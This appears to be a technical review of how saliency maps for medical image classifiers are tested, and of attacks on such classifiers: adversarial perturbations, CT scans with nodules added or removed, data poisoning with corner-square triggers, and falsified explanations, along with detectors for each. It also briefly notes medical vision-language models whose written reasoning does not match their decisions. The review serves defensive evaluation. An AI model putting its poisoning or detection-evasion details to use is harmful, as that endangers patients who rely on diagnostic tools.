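In the best-known cases of shortcut learning, researchers suspected a fault before they looked at an explanation, so those cases are weak evidence that explanations alone can reveal a shortcut. Better tests start from something researchers know for certain. They can scramble a network's weights, which erases what it learned, or delete part of an image and record the new score. They can also compare heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of the disease. In the hardest test, they plant a shortcut and see whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it from the explanations.

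### Randomising the weights

An attribution map that reflects what a network has learned should change when its learned weights are removed. To test this, a developer computes the map for a chest X-ray, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same X-ray and label. If the two maps look alike, the pattern probably comes from the image itself, such as the edges of the ribs.

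Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran this test on eight attribution methods. They trained networks on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for detecting a collapsed lung and one for pneumonia, and randomised the weights layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the class score. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. A method passed if, once every layer was randomised, the SSIM between its original and new maps was lower than the average for 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network.

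Five of the eight methods failed on the collapsed-lung films and two on the pneumonia films. Grad-CAM passed on both, as did guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, failed on both, even though it was the best of the eight at locating the disease. Three methods failed on one set of films and passed on the other, so the result depends on the task as well as the method.

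The result also depends on the network. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to three networks and correlated the maps with those from randomised copies of the networks. The correlation was 0.512 for DenseNet-121, 0.263 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.164 for Swin-B, a vision transformer. They counted the DenseNet-121 result as a marginal failure.

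The result of a randomisation test also depends on how many of the network's layers are randomised. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies which found that methods like guided backpropagation barely respond to changes in a network's later layers. Guided backpropagation passed Arun and colleagues' test because they judged it after randomising all the layers. A saliency map that depends only on the early layers would pass that version of the test, even though the later layers combine the detected features into a diagnosis.

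One objection to the test is that a sound method can fail it, because some of the similarity between the maps from the trained and random networks is legitimate. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives large attributions to bright objects, such as a metal tag, even when the network is random. Both maps will therefore share the film's bright areas because of how the method defines an attribution.

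The other objection is that a map can pass the test without reflecting the network correctly. A program that used the weights only to pick a random pattern of dots would pass easily, because randomising the weights would produce a completely different map. The test can still expose a map that ignores the network.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The deletion test checks whether removing the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest lowers the classifier's predicted probability. The software removes these pixels first, usually by painting them grey, and runs the classifier again. It continues down the ranking until no pixels are left, then plots the probability against the share of pixels deleted. A small area under this curve means that the probability fell early. If the probabilities at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% deleted are 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the area is 0.30. If a worse map is used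 and the probabilities are 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, the area is 0.75. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest-ranked, so a large area is better.

The teaching notebook *When Explanations Lie* includes a deletion test on a classifier that learned to recognise pneumonia from a bright square in the corner of the film. The classifier gave the test film a pneumonia probability of 1.00 with the square and 0.40 without it, so a good saliency map should highlight the square. SmoothGrad produces its map by averaging the input gradients of many noisy copies of a film.

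| Method | Share of the map on the square | Deletion area, classifier with the shortcut | Deletion area, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 26% | 0.897 | 0.998 |
| SmoothGrad | 27% | 0.886 | 0.999 |
| Integrated gradients | 57% | 0.864 | 0.990 |
| Occlusion | 100% | 0.296 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | 0.781 | 0.997 |

Grad-CAM came second on the deletion test but placed only 2% of its attribution on the square. The square covers 1.6% of the film, so a map that spread its attribution evenly would have done about as well. Grad-CAM may have done well on the deletion test because it ranks pixels in large connected blocks. Deleting these blocks soon leaves an image that no longer resembles an X-ray, and the probability may fall for that reason alone.

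The last column shows the same problem in reverse. For four of the five methods, the ordinary classifier's probability of pneumonia averaged at least 0.99 over the whole deletion, so it remained almost certain of pneumonia while nearly the entire film turned grey. These curves mostly measure how the classifier reacts to grey images, which it never saw in training. Occlusion also leads partly because its map comes from covering patches with the same grey that the test uses. These results come from one small network and one film per classifier, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but the flaws in the test don't depend on it.

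Duplicate signals can make this test misleading, as they can with occlusion. A map that correctly ranks the tag first will do poorly on the test if the diseased lung alone can keep the network's score high. A developer could retrain the network on films that contain the grey gaps so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the test would then evaluate a different network from the one in use.

*Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* (2026) used both deletion and insertion tests to check whether Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ explain two dermatology models equally well for patients with different skin tones. The answer depended heavily on the model and on which test was used.

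In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) alter the text and images in questions about chest X-rays and check whether the model's written step-by-step reasoning reflects what changed its answer. They argue that existing evaluations rarely catch reasoning that sounds right but doesn't match the decision, because they mostly score the answer or its format.

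### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Many studies test whether the heatmap marks the diseased area, without examining the network's internals. The best-known benchmark, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, on ten findings in a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and three others outlined them again to measure how closely experts agree.

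The software turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping only the values above a threshold. Saporta and colleagues then measured overlap, again as the shared area divided by the total area, and the hit rate, the share of films in which the hottest pixel falls inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best, and the researchers compared this combination with the second group of radiologists.

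Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The overlap gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregular findings, which makes sense because its maps are coarse. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was more than twice the radiologists'. Experts often disagree about where such an area ends. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding they agreed on most, the radiologists' average overlap was only 0.72, so an overlap of 1 isn't a realistic target for a heatmap.

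As a baseline, Arun and colleagues averaged all the radiologists' outlines from the training and validation films into a single map. They used this map, which involves no classifier, for every test film. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map highlights most of the diseased pixels and few others.

| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
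| Average of earlier outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

On the pneumonia films, only XRAI beat the average map. A method can therefore get a respectable localisation score just by marking where pneumonia usually appears. Because of the result in the last row, Arun and colleagues advise hospitals that want to locate disease to use a network trained on outlines rather than a heatmap from a network trained only on labels.

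Newer models have similar trouble. *XBench* (2025) used 12,601 cases covering 36 findings to test seven models that had learned from images and text. Extra training on chest X-rays helped the models locate large, well-defined findings, but they still did poorly on small, overlapping and diffuse ones.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a very different result. On 912 CT images, Grad-CAM's average overlap with radiologists' outlines of the lesions was 0.72, and the heatmap's hottest point fell inside the lesion 91% of the time. CT is easier in one respect, because ribs don't lie on top of the lung, but 0.72 equals the best agreement that Saporta and colleagues found between experts who were outlining a much larger and more obvious target. Because the team tested its own classifier and Grad-CAM is so coarse, a result this good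 needs independent confirmation.

### Whose fault is a missed lesion?

Poor overlap doesn't show whether the classifier or the heatmap is at fault, as with the bone tumours that Jones Ortega and colleagues studied. If a classifier correctly reports a lung lesion and the heatmap highlights the shoulder, the map may be wrong, or the classifier may have relied on a tag there. Both may also be at fault, if the classifier used a shortcut elsewhere in the film. Saporta and colleagues make this argument about their own benchmark and conclude only that developers shouldn't rely on heatmaps to check whether a classifier uses the right part of the image.

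The classifier detected medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hottest pixel landed on a device in only 35.5% of films, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. The heatmap may be at fault, since a pacemaker is bright and easy to see. But the radiologists were told to leave out heart-monitor wires and stickers on the skin. These are common in patients who also have tubes, so a classifier could easily learn to use them, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted a monitor wire would count as a miss.

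Editing the image helps to distinguish between these explanations. If removing the lesion from the film lowers the score, the classifier relied on the lesion, and a map that misses it is wrong. If the score stays the same, the map should not have highlighted the lesion in the first place. *MedicalPatchNet* instead uses a classifier that scores patches of the film, and those scores are meant to serve as the explanation. When the diagnosis is computed directly from the patch scores, a bad map reflects an error in the classifier.

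Researchers still tend to treat overlap as a sign of quality. Jones Ortega and colleagues warned about the measure themselves, but they chose EfficientNet-B3 over the more accurate ConvNeXt-Tiny for the next stage of their work partly because EfficientNet-B3's heatmaps overlapped more with the tumours.

The audit by Zain and colleagues shows that a well-placed heatmap proves little about the diagnosis. They computed 1,528 integrated-gradients maps for VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of finding. They used boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on. Even when the classifier was right, on average no more than 15.3% of a map's attribution fell inside the boxes.

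In one group of errors, the film showed a real abnormality but the classifier gave it the wrong label. Zain and colleagues found that the maps for these errors put 9.8% more attribution on the abnormality than expected by chance, and a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by luck (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶). Because such a map highlights a diseased area, a doctor looking at it could easily accept the wrong diagnosis.

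Missed findings produced the same effect. Zain and colleagues called a miss "attentive" when the map highlighted the finding that the classifier failed to report, and "blind" when it didn't. For Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. The heart is large and near the middle of the film, so a map can fairly easily highlight it without that meaning much. The rule for choosing which label to explain also left out collapsed lung and two other important findings, and the audit covers only one collection. Even so, the results are a good reason to review the heatmaps for wrong answers as well as correct ones.

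Many reviews of explanations leave out cases that the classifier got wrong. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heatmaps, all from films that the classifier had labelled correctly. The average rating was 4.39 out of 5, and the clinicians saw attention to artefacts in 9% of the maps. Without ratings for incorrectly labelled films, nobody can tell whether a label is more likely to be correct when its heatmap looks plausible.

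### A planted shortcut that the reader doesn't know about

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether an explanation can alert people to a flaw they don't know to look for, which is the case that matters most for safety. They imagine an engineer who must decide whether a finished classifier for knee arthritis is fit for a hospital. The classifier relies on a hospital tag, but nobody has told her about tags.

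The experiments used hand X-rays for estimating bone maturity, knee X-rays, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, the training images for one label had an added spurious signal, which was a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For instance, the tag "MGH" appeared only on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that a network uses it, so they measured this with a spurious score:

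spurious score = P(the classifier answers j after the signal is added | it did not answer j before)

Here j is the label that goes with the signal. If a classifier gives 200 untagged films a label other than "pre-puberty", and 180 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a classifier spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every label. Unlike the studies of overlap, they knew whether each classifier was spurious or normal before computing any explanations.

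The study compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The known-signal measure compares the spurious classifier's map of a tagged film with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high value is good. The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal classifiers' maps of an untagged film, to represent the situation of an engineer who has no tagged films. A high value is bad because the faulty classifier's maps then look normal. The false-alarm measure compares the two classifiers' maps of a tagged film, and a high value is bad because the healthy classifier then looks faulty. A variant compares the normal classifier's map with the ideal tag-only map.

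These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlight the tag when the film contains it and the classifier relies on it, but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the classifier ignores it. In the dog photographs, the normal classifier's input-gradient maps were closer to the tag-only map (0.76) than the spurious classifier's were (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a good classifier.

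Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the maps do not alert users to a signal they don't already know about. This is convincing for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, values of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the faulty classifier's maps did look different from the normal classifier's. But an engineer with only one classifier has nothing to compare its maps with. The difference also may not be due to the tag. Arun and colleagues compared maps from two networks of the same design that they had trained separately on the same films, with no planted signal in either. The SSIM for SmoothGrad was only 0.18 on the collapsed-lung films and 0.27 on the pneumonia films. A comparison between two normal classifiers would show how much of the difference is meaningful.

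The blurred background was harder to detect. For the hand X-rays, the spurious classifier's maps had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the ideal map, even on blurred films. The paper's appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, which are difficult to reconcile with the lower figures. Poor results for blur are plausible, since a reader who sees a highlighted background has no obvious reason to think of its sharpness.

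Concept activation vectors revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers tested "tag" or "stripes" as a concept. When they tested only the concepts a radiologist would choose, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal classifiers. Dividing images into segments and using those as concepts removes the need to guess which concepts to test, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

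Ranking the training images by influence had the same limitation and could also mislead. If the test film carried the tag, more of its most influential training films carried it too, which would help someone who thought to look for tags. But the most influential films also shared the test film's label more often than a normal classifier's did. Researchers use that agreement as a sign of a good explanation, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut can appear more trustworthy than one that doesn't.

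### How 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 participants, because similarity scores can't measure what a person would notice. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some knew that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. The participants weren't clinicians and the task wasn't medical, so the experiment can't show how well a radiologist would do with X-rays.

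| Median rating | No explanation | SmoothGrad | Concept activation | Influential training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal classifier, no warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Normal classifier, warning | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Spurious classifier, no warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Spurious classifier, warning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the spurious classifier, giving it a median rating of 2. Without a warning, all three explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3. Adebayo and colleagues mark this drop as statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a rating of 3 doesn't stop the classifier from going into use. The influential images lowered the normal classifier's rating by just as much.

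One-point differences also need caution. Among people who were warned but given no explanation, the spurious classifier got a higher median than the normal one, for no good reason. The broader finding is more secure because it agrees with the earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which participants couldn't tell from attribution maps whether a network used the caption or the picture.

### Training a classifier to read the explanations

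Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed part of this conclusion, arguing that the measures of Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. For example, when they replaced an ideal heatmap with pure noise, its known-signal score fell only from 1.000 to 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the score evidently depends on how the software computes it. The measures also use different units for heatmaps, concepts and influential images, so a developer can't use them to choose between these types of explanation.

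Cardozo and colleagues instead tested whether the explanations contain any information about the shortcut, even if no human can see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 140 of these networks to predict whether an explanation came from a network that relied on the signal. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

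The images were simple computer-drawn shapes from the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. Integrated gradients produced the heatmaps, and the method that saves the network at several points during training identified the influential images.

| Collection and planted signal | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, corner square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
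| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, corner square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Every score is above 50%. More surprisingly, the judge often succeeded with images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the label associated with it. For such images in 3dshapes, its accuracy with heatmaps was at least 98.4%, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would reveal the shortcut. In dSprites, its accuracy was between 59.0% and 68.9%.

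The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person with one classifier and no hint would notice the fault. Cardozo and colleagues trained their judge on explanations from 140 networks, each marked as spurious or normal, and then tested it on the same signal. The signal was unknown to the judge only in that nobody had described it. A hospital that could assemble such a training set would already know which shortcut to look for. Each judge dealt with a single signal, so the experiments do not show whether a judge trained on the corner square could recognise a network that relies on the stripe, which would be more useful to know.

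What the judge detected is also unclear. A network that can get the right answer from a corner square may learn little about shapes, which could change its heatmaps for every image. If so, the judge would work well for the extreme shortcuts in this experiment but less well for a medical classifier that uses a tag alongside real signs of disease. Heatmaps of chest X-rays also vary far more than those of drawn shapes.

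Fel and colleagues' search for chest drains comes closer to what the engineer in the example needs, because their language model picked out drains without a hint. But it listed several other candidates too, and an engineer without drain labels would have to test each one, for example by erasing it from a set of films and measuring how much the scores change.

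## Tampered images, planted triggers and falsified explanations

The researchers who planted shortcuts in these tests did not try to hide them, but an attacker would. Some attacks alter the image by perturbing its pixels or by adding or removing a finding. Others alter the classifier by giving it a backdoor or by making its explanations look legitimate. Attribution maps are most useful when the manipulation is confined to one small area of the image, and they help little against most other attacks.

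### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation can be invisible because a class score depends on so many pixels. In a film of 50,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, an attacker might change every pixel by less than 0.01, with each change raising the score by 0.00008. Together the changes would raise the score by 4, from −2 to 2, and the probability of pneumonia from 0.12 to 0.88. No single pixel would contribute enough to stand out on a map.

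The map of an attacked image shows which regions support the wrong label, and it may look strange or normal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who changed a classifier's answers on medical images while the maps stayed close to the originals. A normal-looking map is therefore poor evidence that nobody has altered the image.

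Some detectors examine the image itself instead. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN Based Medical Diagnostics* observes that perturbations often add fine detail that disturbs an X-ray's natural statistics. Compression and resizing also change fine detail, so a developer would need to measure false alarms on the hospital's own files.

Developers can also choose a network that is harder to fool. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* compares network designs on attacked skin images. Designs that borrow ideas from transformers, such as ConvNeXt, outperformed those built for mobile phones, such as EfficientNet-B2, by more than 25%. The EfficientNet that Jones Ortega and colleagues chose over a ConvNeXt for bone tumours may therefore be easier to fool, although it was a larger version than B2.

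Resistance to attack and good heatmaps don't always conflict. Jahangiri and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) found that the explanations of robust fracture classifiers lay closer to the fractures an orthopaedic surgeon had marked. They conclude that robustness makes a network more likely to use relevant anatomy. That may be right, but robust networks could also have smoother gradients, which would make their heatmaps cleaner without changing what the networks rely on.

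### Scans with findings added or removed

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues used a generative model called CT-GAN to add lung nodules to some CT scans and remove them from others. The altered scans fooled three radiologists and a screening classifier in most cases, and the radiologists still made many mistakes after learning that some scans were fake.

An attribution map doesn't help much in detecting a tampered scan, because the classifier is working as intended. It has learned to respond to nodules, and the scan appears to contain one. A faithful map will highlight the fake nodule, as a radiologist would expect, which makes the forgery more convincing. If someone has removed a nodule, there is nothing for the classifier to respond to or the map to highlight.

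A separate classifier trained to distinguish edited scans from genuine ones could do better, and its maps might show where the edit is. But it might have learned only the traces of one editing program, so it would need testing on scans edited with software that was not used for the training scans.

An integrity record makes it possible to detect a forged image without relying on its appearance. When the scanner saves a file, software computes a short fingerprint of its contents, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash, so anyone can later check whether the file is the one the scanner produced. The record has to start at the scanner, because a hash computed after tampering would match the forged file. Ordinary compression and cropping also change the hash, so the hospital has to log every legitimate change or keep the original file.

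### Finding a trigger by moving it to other images

Attribution maps are better suited to detecting backdoors, at least when the trigger is a small patch. If adding a white square to any film makes a classifier output "no pneumonia", the square must strongly influence the score, and a map should highlight it. But many harmless regions also influence the score, so a bright spot alone doesn't identify a trigger.

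*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) added a test that copies the highlighted region onto other images and checks whether the model then gives them the same answer. This helps distinguish a trigger, which has to work on almost any image, from an ordinary object, which usually matters only in its own picture.

1. The software computes a Grad-CAM map for the classifier's answer and keeps the area above 15% of the map's maximum. It also tries removing any parts that support other likely labels.
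2. It pastes this area onto a set of clean images and counts how many switch to the suspicious label.
3. It pastes random noise of the same shape onto the same images and records the classifier's average confidence.
4. It compares both numbers with those from clean images and flags the image if they are unusual.

The third step is necessary because a large patch can change the answer just by covering something important. Suppose pasting the white square onto 100 pneumonia films changes the classifier's answer to "no pneumonia" for 97 of them, while pasting noise leaves it about as confident as before. Then the content of the square must be responsible. The method uses the map only to suggest a region, then tests on other images whether that region matters.

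On non-medical images, the software caught 96.22% of attacked inputs and correctly passed 95.36% of clean ones, averaged over three kinds of attack. At those rates, if a hospital screened 10,000 films and 10 carried a trigger, the software would catch nearly all 10, but staff would also have to check about 460 false alarms.

One of the method's assumptions is also weaker in diagnosis. Chou and colleagues expected small harmless objects pasted into another picture to have little effect on the answer. That is reasonable for everyday photographs, but a real nodule pasted onto a healthy lung should change the answer, and could turn "no nodule" into "nodule" just as a trigger would. A hospital tag that the classifier learned to rely on by accident would also look like a trigger. Someone therefore has to look at each flagged patch. A radiologist can tell a nodule from a white square, but may not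 be able to tell whether someone planted the square as a trigger or the classifier learned to rely on it by accident.

Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could avoid this kind of detection. Chou and colleagues tested their method against attackers who knew how it worked, and found that a patch weak enough to escape detection no longer worked on most images. But Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, warn that attackers can design triggers that stand out less on a map. They add that the approach assumes a compact trigger that works on many images, so triggers that spread over the image or differ from one image to the next often escape. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) likewise describes explanations as most useful when the trigger leaves a spatial or statistical footprint.

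### Triggers that cover the whole image

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, compared the attention maps of images with patch triggers and images with faint triggers blended into every pixel. The patch drew attention to one small area but the blended trigger did not, so a detector that looked for a concentrated spot would miss the blended trigger.

They also noticed that while either kind of trigger is active, the rest of the image has almost no effect on the network. Their detector uses this by dividing the image into 256 squares, adding them to a mask one at a time in random order, and recording the network's activations at each step. The activations change gradually for a clean image, but for a triggered image they hardly change until the mask covers enough of the trigger to disable it, and then they jump. If the activations form more than one cluster, the detector flags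 the image.

This method caught between 83% and 97% of triggered images in five tests on non-medical pictures. It caught 97% of images with the blended trigger, compared with 41% and 7% for two older detectors. In the test with the lowest detection rate, about half of the missed images did not set off the backdoor, so missing them did no harm.

The detector also raised false alarms on 17% to 28% of clean images. In the test of the blended trigger, 5% of the images carried it. At that rate, in a set of 1,000 images, the detector would correctly flag about 49 of the 50 that carried the trigger and wrongly flag about 226 clean ones. Huang and colleagues report that a different setting brings false alarms close to zero and detects only slightly fewer triggers, but a hospital would have to confirm that on its own scans. Heavy JPEG compression also defeated the detector on one of the two networks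 they tested.

### Detectors that do not use explanations

Other detectors do not use explanation maps. Abbasi and colleagues describe one that mixes each incoming image with various disturbances and flags the image if the classifier's prediction changes unusually little. Another checks the classifier before use by searching, for each label, for the smallest pattern that would make the classifier assign that label to any image. It flags a possible backdoor if one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others. This method has little to compare when a classifier has only two labels, as a pneumonia classifier may.

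*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes a detector that is trained on clean and backdoored models and then used to check new models for backdoors. It resembles the one Cardozo and colleagues trained to recognise shortcuts and has a similar weakness, since its success depends heavily on which models it was trained on.

A developer who has the training images can search them for signs of poisoning. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, combined two established methods for doing this and tested them on chest X-rays. Tamang added a small white square to the corner of some pneumonia films and labelled them "normal". The "normal" class then contained both healthy films and relabelled pneumonia films, which both methods try to separate by the activations they produce in the model.

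The first method, spectral signatures, finds the direction v along which the activations within one label vary most. It scores each film by its squared distance from the average along that direction:

sᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

Here aᵢ is the film's activations and ā is the average for its label. Suppose 95 healthy films lie at 0 along this direction and 5 poisoned films lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so each healthy film scores 0.25 and each poisoned film scores 90.25.

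Activation clustering, the second method, sorts the films under each label into two groups. Because the algorithm always produces two groups, even for a clean label, the software treats the smaller one as suspicious only if it contains at most 35% of the films. The combined score is

g = ½ × (the film's spectral rank within its label, from 0 to 1) + ½ × (1 if the film is in a suspicious group, otherwise 0)

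Tamang ran the same tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday photographs in ten equal classes.

| Training images poisoned | Spectral signatures, AUC | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined score, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays, 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
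| CIFAR-10, 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The X-ray results are nearly perfect, and the backdoors worked. With 1% of the films poisoned, the square made the classifier label 98.9% of pneumonia films "normal". Its accuracy on ordinary films was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% without poisoning, so normal testing would have missed the attack.

In the last row, both detectors failed, although the trigger worked on 97.2% of images. Clustering probably failed because of the 35% limit. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the collection, so when an attacker moves 10% of the images into one class, half of that class is poisoned and neither group looks like a minority. On the X-rays, the same rate of poisoning affected only 28% of the "normal" films. Tamang considers this explanation consistent with the results but unconfirmed, and doesn't explain why spectral signatures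 failed.

Under the formula, if 50 films lie at 0 and 50 at 10, the average is 5 and every film scores 25, so the score can't separate the two groups. The AUCs in the table also fall as the poisoned share of the label rises. Both detectors therefore seem to work only when poisoned images are a minority within their label, and averaging two detectors that fail under the same condition doesn't help.

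The study doesn't show that the combined score is better than clustering alone. In one X-ray run, clustering found every poisoned film without a false alarm, and requiring both detectors to agree reduced the share found to 61.7%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, clustering wrongly flagged about 3% in two runs out of five and none in the other three, for unknown reasons. The X-rays were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the only trigger tested was a visible square in a fixed corner, not the faint, spread-out triggers that other researchers have designed for medical images.

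### How far maps move under noise and attack

An explanation map can be useful for detecting tampering only if it stays stable when nothing important has changed. The guidelines *FUTURE-AI* (2021) recommended testing whether explanations stay consistent under small perturbations. Repetto and colleagues have since run this test on ten attribution methods and eight networks, using skin images, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays.

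One set of tests altered the image to disturb the map without changing the classifier's answer. No pixel changed by more than 2/255 of the brightness range, which is too little to see. The other set lowered the contrast, compressed the image or added speckle, as can happen in ordinary use.

They compared the maps before and after with the structural similarity index (SSIM) and with a measure of their own, which tolerates small shifts in position. It smooths each map, rescales it so that the values add up to 1, and computes

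ρ = 1 − JSD(D₁, D₂)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a map puts all its weight on the tag before the disturbance and splits it equally between the tag and the lung afterwards, ρ is still about 0.69. Two unrelated maps of random speckle can also score about 0.7, because both spread their values over the whole image. A ρ of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of stability.

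These are the results for skin images and the DenseNet-121 network:

| Method | SSIM, attack | SSIM, lower contrast | ρ, attack | ρ, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

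Lowering the contrast reduced the network's accuracy only from 92% to 91% and barely changed Grad-CAM's maps, but the maps changed a great deal under attack. The input gradient was unstable in both tests, at least as measured by SSIM.

SmoothGrad was the most stable method under attack, but its maps changed slightly more when the contrast fell than they did under attack. With another network, ResNet-50, its SSIM was 0.61 or 0.62 under the attack, lower contrast, compression and speckle. Much of the change in its maps may come from the random noise that SmoothGrad adds, so the method may be more robust than these figures suggest. Running it twice on an unaltered image would show how much the noise contributes.

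The results for compression and speckle are harder to interpret because both also made the classifiers less accurate. DenseNet-121's accuracy fell to 74% with compression and 75% with speckle, and a network's map should change when its prediction changes.

The choice of method matters just as much for vision transformers. On attacked chest X-rays, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers kept an SSIM of 0.92 on one network, while LibraGrad, another recent method, fell to 0.27. Under ordinary noise, LibraGrad often did better on ρ. Repetto and colleagues found no method that was best by every measure. Stability also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a program that highlighted the centre of every film would be perfectly stable without explaining how the model reached its output.

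### Falsified explanations and independent checks

Explanations can also be falsified, including those of prototype networks. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) showed this with classifiers of skin lesions and bone X-rays. A hospital therefore can't treat a reassuring explanation as proof that a classifier is sound, even when the classifier is interpretable by design.

The hospital, or an auditor working for it, needs to run the classifier independently of the company that sells it, because heatmaps chosen by the seller are not enough. An auditor can run occlusion and transplant tests using only the classifier's scores, whatever the explanation looks like, but needs the classifier's weights and the training images to search for poisoned images. Even with this access, the auditor may not find a trigger.

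Searching the training images also can't find a backdoor that someone added by editing the classifier's weights after training. Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking where a model file came from and whether anyone has changed it. A signed hash can reveal changes to a model file, as it can for a scan. If the auditor records the hash of the version that passed the tests, the hospital can confirm that it is running the same version. The hash can't show that this version was free of backdoors, and every update needs a new hash and new tests.

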